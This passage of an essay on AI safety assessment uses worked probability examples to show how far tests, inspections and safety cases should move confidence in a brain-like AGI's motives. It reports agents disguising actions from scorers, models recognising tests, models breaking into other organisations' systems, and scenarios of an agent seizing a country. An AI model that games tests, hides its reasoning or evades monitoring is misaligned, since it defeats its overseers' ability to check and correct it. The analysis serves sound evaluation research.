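In a hypothetical set of 100 releases, 95 go as the tests predicted. Four of the five that go wrong become public, but only two of the successful ones get a detailed report, because few people want to read about an update that worked. Someone who counted the published cases would find four failures in six and conclude that tests are wrong two times out of three, when they are actually wrong one time in 20.

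The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because a model that misled its users skilfully might never appear in a list of failures. Flattery annoyed millions of people and the attack affected another company, so both were likely to be noticed. According to Rai, OpenAI has been reviewing what its newer models did during testing and has said that it may find more incidents, so even the company doesn't yet have a full count. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions. The examples were small and aimed at the scoring program, but the same tricks would affect the records that human investigators rely on.

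Models shelved because of a test result are also missing from the record, since they have no behaviour after release to compare with that result. Nobody finds out whether the test stopped a dangerous model or a harmless one.

The study of replayed conversations avoids much of this bias because Williams and colleagues chose their 20 kinds of misbehaviour in advance and published the results for all of them. If companies did the same for every release, the published results would show how often such forecasts are right. They would still cover only misbehaviour that a grader can recognise, and graders often depend on a model's written reasoning to detect deception.

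Outsiders who work inside a company could also record cases that would never make the news. In November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring on site. These assessors could count how many of the testers' warnings came true and how many didn't, which would show how well a tester's unease predicts problems. They would have to start a new count for a brain-like AGI.

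## Weighing the evidence before a decision to deploy

Without a count like that, the people who decide whether to release the first brain-like AGI will have to rely on a partial theory of its drives, many test results, some inspections, and whatever they have learned from other kinds of AI. They must use these to judge whether the agent is safe enough for a particular job.

### What a single pass is worth

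The likelihood ratio shows how far one result should move that judgement. In a hypothetical example, developers initially think there is a 10% chance that their agent is badly motivated. The agent then passes a test that a well-motivated agent would pass 99% of the time. How much this should reassure the developers depends on how often a badly motivated agent would also pass.

The calculation is easiest with odds:

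*odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio*

Before the test, the odds are 9 to 1 that the agent is well motivated, and well-motivated agents pass 99% of the time. If badly motivated agents pass 90% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and raises the odds only to 9.9 to 1. The chance that the agent is badly motivated falls from 10% to about 9.2%. If badly motivated agents pass 10% of the time, the ratio is 9.9, the odds rise to about 89 to 1, and the chance falls to about 1.1%.

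A developer could announce either result in the same words. Trying the test on agents with planted faults would help developers tell which kind they have. If they think the two kinds are equally likely, they should expect a badly motivated agent to pass half the time, and a pass leaves a risk of about 5.3% that the agent is badly motivated.

Even the weaker test is worth running, because a failure on it would raise the risk from 10% to about 53%.

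The starting figure of 10% matters as much as the test. A sceptic who began at 50% and saw the agent pass the better test would end at 9.2%, the same figure the developers reach after the weaker one. Nobody has a base rate for brain-like AGIs, so people will disagree about the starting figure. They may still agree about how often a bad agent would pass, so that number would be useful for developers to publish.

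### Ten tests with one blind spot

Suppose the agent passes ten of the better tests. If a badly motivated agent had an independent 10% chance of passing each one, it would pass all ten only once in ten billion attempts, and developers could stop worrying.

But perhaps one in ten badly motivated agents can recognise this kind of test and always pass it, while the rest always fail. A badly motivated agent still has a 10% chance of passing the first test, but any that pass can recognise the tests, so they will pass the remaining nine tests too. The risk is about 1% after the first test and stays there through the tenth.

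Real tests usually overlap only partly. If only 5% of badly motivated agents recognise the tests, and the rest sometimes pass by luck, ten passes reduce the risk to about 0.6%. More tests of the same kind will hardly reduce it further.

A different kind of evidence can lower the risk more than further tests, even if it isn't very good. In the example where the risk was stuck at about 1%, suppose an inspection misses half of the agents that recognise tests and clears 95% of well-motivated ones. If it finds nothing, the risk falls to about 0.6%, a larger reduction than the last nine tests combined produced.

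According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an automated search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems. Repeating the search would not have found a fourth case, because its transcript was in a set that the search had left out. Staff noticed the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

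Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This second search is much stronger evidence because it covered many more kinds of work. It may have a blind spot too, since a Claude reviewing a transcript might overlook the same things as the Claude that did the work.

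With a social agent, the most likely source of shared error is the theory of its drives. Developers would use that theory to write the reward function, choose the tests and decide what to look for inside the agent. If the theory is wrong about what makes an agent proud of its honesty, all three could be wrong, and the results would still agree.

### Observations that should change confidence

For an agent with Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, the reasons in this table come from its design and from experience with other kinds of agent.

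| Observation | Effect on confidence in the agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers write down how the agent will behave in a new setting, and they turn out to be right | Raises it | The prediction could have failed, whereas an explanation that comes afterwards can fit almost anything |
| The agent stays honest after it gains power over people or learns that nobody can check its claims | Raises it, if the agent believes the change is real | An agent that only wanted to please people would probably begin to lie |
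| The agent stays honest among people who prefer flattery | Raises it | Honesty now costs the agent approval |
| Removing the idea "that would be dishonest" makes the agent lie, but removing "Hugh will be pleased" doesn't | Raises it | Inspection and behaviour support the same explanation, and they often go wrong for different reasons |
| The agent comforts people, but the ideas that drive its choices are mostly about who is watching | Lowers it | The kindness may stop when the agent thinks it is alone |
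| The agent does something that the theory ruled out, even something pleasant | Lowers it | The theory is wrong somewhere, and much of the other evidence depends on it |
| Two agents trained with the same drives develop different characters | Lowers it | Results for one agent are a poorer guide to the next |
| The agent passes another thousand tests of a familiar kind | Hardly changes it | A bad agent that passed the first thousand would probably pass these too |
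| The agent explains movingly why it cares about people | Hardly changes it | Any agent that understands people well could do this |

Unexpected behaviour can greatly raise the estimated risk of deploying an agent, even if the behaviour is harmless. In another invented example, developers give their theory an 80% chance of being right. If it is right, the chance that the agent is badly motivated is 1%, and if it is wrong, the chance is 50%, so the overall risk is about 11%. Then the agent starts to avoid praise, which is harmless but had only a 1% chance of happening if the theory was right, compared with 20% if it was wrong. The theory's chance of being right drops to about 17%, and the risk rises to about 42%.

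OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use inside the company of a model trained to work for long periods revealed kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited access. The new tests should catch the same failures if they happen again, but the old tests missed several kinds, which suggests there may be others nobody has seen yet.

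### Safety cases

Companies in aviation and nuclear power write safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular context, and suggests that AI developers write them too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that the argument must be defensible, meaning it should survive criticism from people who didn't write it.

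The claim that an agent is safe is too vague to test unless it specifies the context in which the agent will be used. A more specific claim would be that the agent can safely schedule operations in one hospital for three months, with a nurse approving each change. People can divide this claim into parts. They might argue that the agent wouldn't want to harm patients, that the nurse would reject a dangerous schedule, and that the hospital could switch the agent off in time.

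The strength of the argument depends on how its parts combine. If a case needs four independent claims to be true and each has a 95% chance, the chance that all four are true is about 81%. A case is stronger when one safeguard can make up for another. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and either is enough to prevent harm, harm occurs 1% of the time if they fail independently, but 10% of the time if they always fail together. An agent with Approval Reward could weaken several safeguards at once by being very likeable. The nurse might stop reading its schedules carefully, and the managers might be reluctant to switch it off.

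On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines tell developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set levels at which this blocks further progress. They also tell developers to keep a model's written reasoning away from the automated graders that reward the model, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its reasoning. The guidelines cover only training, so a safety case that met all of them would not settle whether to release the model.

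The proposal includes a useful defence against shared blind spots. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone from another team must write a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately, and the training team must reply. Each senior reviewer can veto the training run. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company must be ready to pause every affected run immediately. A dissenter inside the company will probably share some of its assumptions, but assigning someone to look for errors is better than relying on people to mention them unprompted.

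By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training, then more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system as the model gets more access to the world. This order makes sense, but it means that OpenAI must rely most on evidence about the model's motives just when it removes the sandbox.

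Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks that carrying out OpenAI's proposal in full would be a huge improvement but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries, among other things, that the proposal relies on listing the remaining risks, when a much more intelligent agent might do something nobody has listed.

### A system card and the argument behind it

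Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers to the company's August *Risk Report* (2026) for the reasons. The *Risk Report* resembles a safety case and makes eight main claims. These include that models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several kinds of misalignment, and that the company has considered enough ways things could go wrong.

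Four lines of evidence support the claim that severe, general and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". The company's experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely". Its experiments with adversarially designed training and its review of how it trained the current models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

None of the four lines of evidence supports "very unlikely" alone, so the conclusion depends on how independent they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has a likelihood ratio of 3 and that someone starts with even odds. If the four were independent, their combined ratio would be 81 and the risk would be about 1.2%. If they were all the same evidence in different forms, the ratio would stay at 3 and the risk would be 25%. The true figure is probably between the two. Undetected evaluation awareness would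 weaken the alignment assessment and probably also what the company learned from testing earlier models.

Outside review can find mistakes in an argument like this, but only if the reviewers can see enough of the evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed one such argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers could check whether the report's conclusions followed from the evidence it presented, but not whether it had left out a set of transcripts. The report also contains a review by Claude, which is even less independent because Claude might share the faults that Anthropic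 is trying to rule out.

It also helps to decide in advance which results would change the rating. Otherwise, a company under pressure to release can always decide that the latest score isn't high enough to worry about. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk of Anthropic's November model is low. But he complains that the company generally gathers a lot of data and then goes by "vibes", and he asks what score on its biological tests would have crossed the next threshold.

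### Claims that good behaviour can't establish

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) want lawmakers to limit how much weight they give to behavioural tests. They argue that such tests can show that a model has some ability, or that its bias stays within certain bounds, but cannot show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that hides its objective during a test produces the same test results as a model that has none.

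Tests can't prove that a model has no hidden objectives, but they can rule out models that hide their objectives poorly. Seth and Sankarapu call testing the best evidence available for many claims.

Tests and safety cases work well in aviation because engineers know a great deal about how aircraft fail, and physics limits the conditions an aircraft can meet. An AGI dealing with people has no such limits on the conditions it can meet, particularly if it changes what people want.

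One proposed remedy is to add three kinds of evidence from inside the model. A probe would have to detect the relevant property, removing the parts of the network responsible for it would have to change the model's behaviour, and comparing the model before and after safety training would have to show that the training produced the property. An independent body would set minimum scores beforehand, and the people checking the company's findings would publish their results even if they couldn't reproduce those findings.

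Fixed scores and compulsory publication would improve almost any safety case. But the three kinds of evidence are less independent than they look, because they all depend on researchers identifying the right pattern. If that pattern represented Hugh's approval rather than honesty, all three could support the same wrong conclusion.

The proposed trial would also avoid the hardest claims. It would accept only claims that checkers can decide using a set of test cases, such as the claim that a model refuses to help make biological weapons. The claim that an agent cares about people wouldn't qualify. A successful trial would usefully show that outsiders can check evidence from inside a model, but nobody could yet use the method to certify a social motive.

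### How much confidence is enough

The same evidence can justify one use of an agent and not another. In a simple calculation, let *p* be the chance that the agent is badly motivated, and suppose that a bad agent causes the full loss while a good one brings the full benefit. Release is worthwhile if

*p < benefit / (benefit + loss)*

If the loss is ten times the benefit, *p* must be below about 9.1%. The agent that passed the weaker test has a risk of 9.2%, slightly above this limit, while the one that passed the better test is well below it. If the loss is a thousand times the benefit, *p* must be below about 0.1%, and neither agent should be released.

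Irreversible mistakes belong in the second group. A hospital that finds its scheduling agent is dishonest can switch it off, compensate the patients and tell other hospitals. But if an agent takes control of a country, people lose the chance to correct the mistake or learn from it. Anthropic's risk report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, and developers of a social agent would have to do the same.

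Risk also grows with scale. An agent that makes more decisions has more chances to cause harm, and copies with the same fault may all fail together. Risk also accumulates across releases. If 20 releases each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is about 18%. A risk that looks tolerable to each company can therefore be intolerable for everyone else. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggests judging AI as people judge airlines, which they expect never to crash. Airlines earned that expectation over decades of flights and accident investigations, but an irreversible failure of AGI might leave nobody to investigate it.

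Developers can start with a small, reversible job and give the agent more power as evidence grows. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a related proposal from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. They want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. These limits could rise as safety methods improve, and companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. They argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if they could no longer understand what it was doing.

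Expanding an agent's authority in stages limits the harm from early mistakes, but it works less well at the highest levels of authority. We can't infer from ten years of honest scheduling what an agent will do when nobody can switch it off. A hospital that has dismissed its human schedulers may also find that it can no longer reverse a decision it thought was reversible.

### Acting without a guarantee

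Some researchers would refuse to release a powerful agent without proof that it is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a programme with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification. Some versions would only prove a limit on the probability of harm. This could work well for an AI that controls a chemical plant, where engineers can write down what must not happen.

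For a social agent, however, the model of the world would have to include people, which is the difficulty Jilk raised. Supporters of the programme could reply that this is a reason to build agents whose work doesn't require a model of people. They would then be rejecting Byrnes's kind of AGI, at least for important jobs, and giving up whatever only an open-ended agent could do.

Others think nobody should build such agents yet. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, citing Axios, reports that some researchers at leading AI companies also question whether to train more capable models before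 safety methods improve.

With a ban, nobody has to estimate an agent's motives from unreliable tests. But the ban has to bind everyone who could build such an agent, and its supporters would still need to say what evidence should end it. If they required certainty about the agent's behaviour in every situation, a ban on learning, social agents would be permanent.

Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that perfect alignment is impossible for a generally intelligent agent, so we should not ask for certainty. In his view, even a robot waiter would need initiative, imagination and lifelong learning to cope with a real restaurant, and these abilities would also let it deceive and disobey. He thinks the most we can get is behaviour that is "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone it affects, and that we should expect no more from AGI than from well-behaved people and trained animals.

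Minai gives good reasons to think that this is the best anyone can achieve, but they don't show that it is good enough. If one act in a million is unacceptable, an agent that makes a billion decisions will commit a thousand unacceptable acts. People keep dogs that might bite because a dog can do only limited harm, and much of their trust in one another depends on nobody being too powerful to stop. Minai himself says that an AGI could out-think people, outlive them and increase its own abilities. His standard seems reasonable for the waiter, but much less so for an agent that runs a country.

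Byrnes, like Minai, would go ahead without a guarantee, but his position differs because *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* assumes that attempts to stop or pause AI have already failed, along with any alternatives people tried instead. Byrnes says a successful pause would be great, though he doesn't expect one. He thinks the situation he describes would probably end in human extinction, and he is looking for plans that are merely "doomed" instead of "super-doomed".

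Whether the evidence justifies releasing an agent depends on how much would be lost by waiting. Suppose a year's use of the agent is worth 1 unit and a catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000. Releasing it now, with a 1.1% risk of catastrophe, has an expected loss of 11. Waiting a year for better evidence gives up 1 unit of benefit, and if it lowers the risk to 0.3%, the later release has an expected loss of 3. The total expected loss is then about 4, so waiting is clearly better.

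If there is also a 5% chance that somebody else's ruthless AGI causes the catastrophe during that year, the expected loss from waiting rises to about 54. Releasing the agent now would then look better, but only if the agent would prevent the other catastrophe. If it wouldn't, the extra 50 applies whether or not the developers wait, and they should still wait. To use Byrnes's argument, a company would therefore need evidence both that its agent was kind and that it could stop a rival's AGI. An agent strong enough to do that could probably also resist its own developers, so they would need to be especially sure of its motives.
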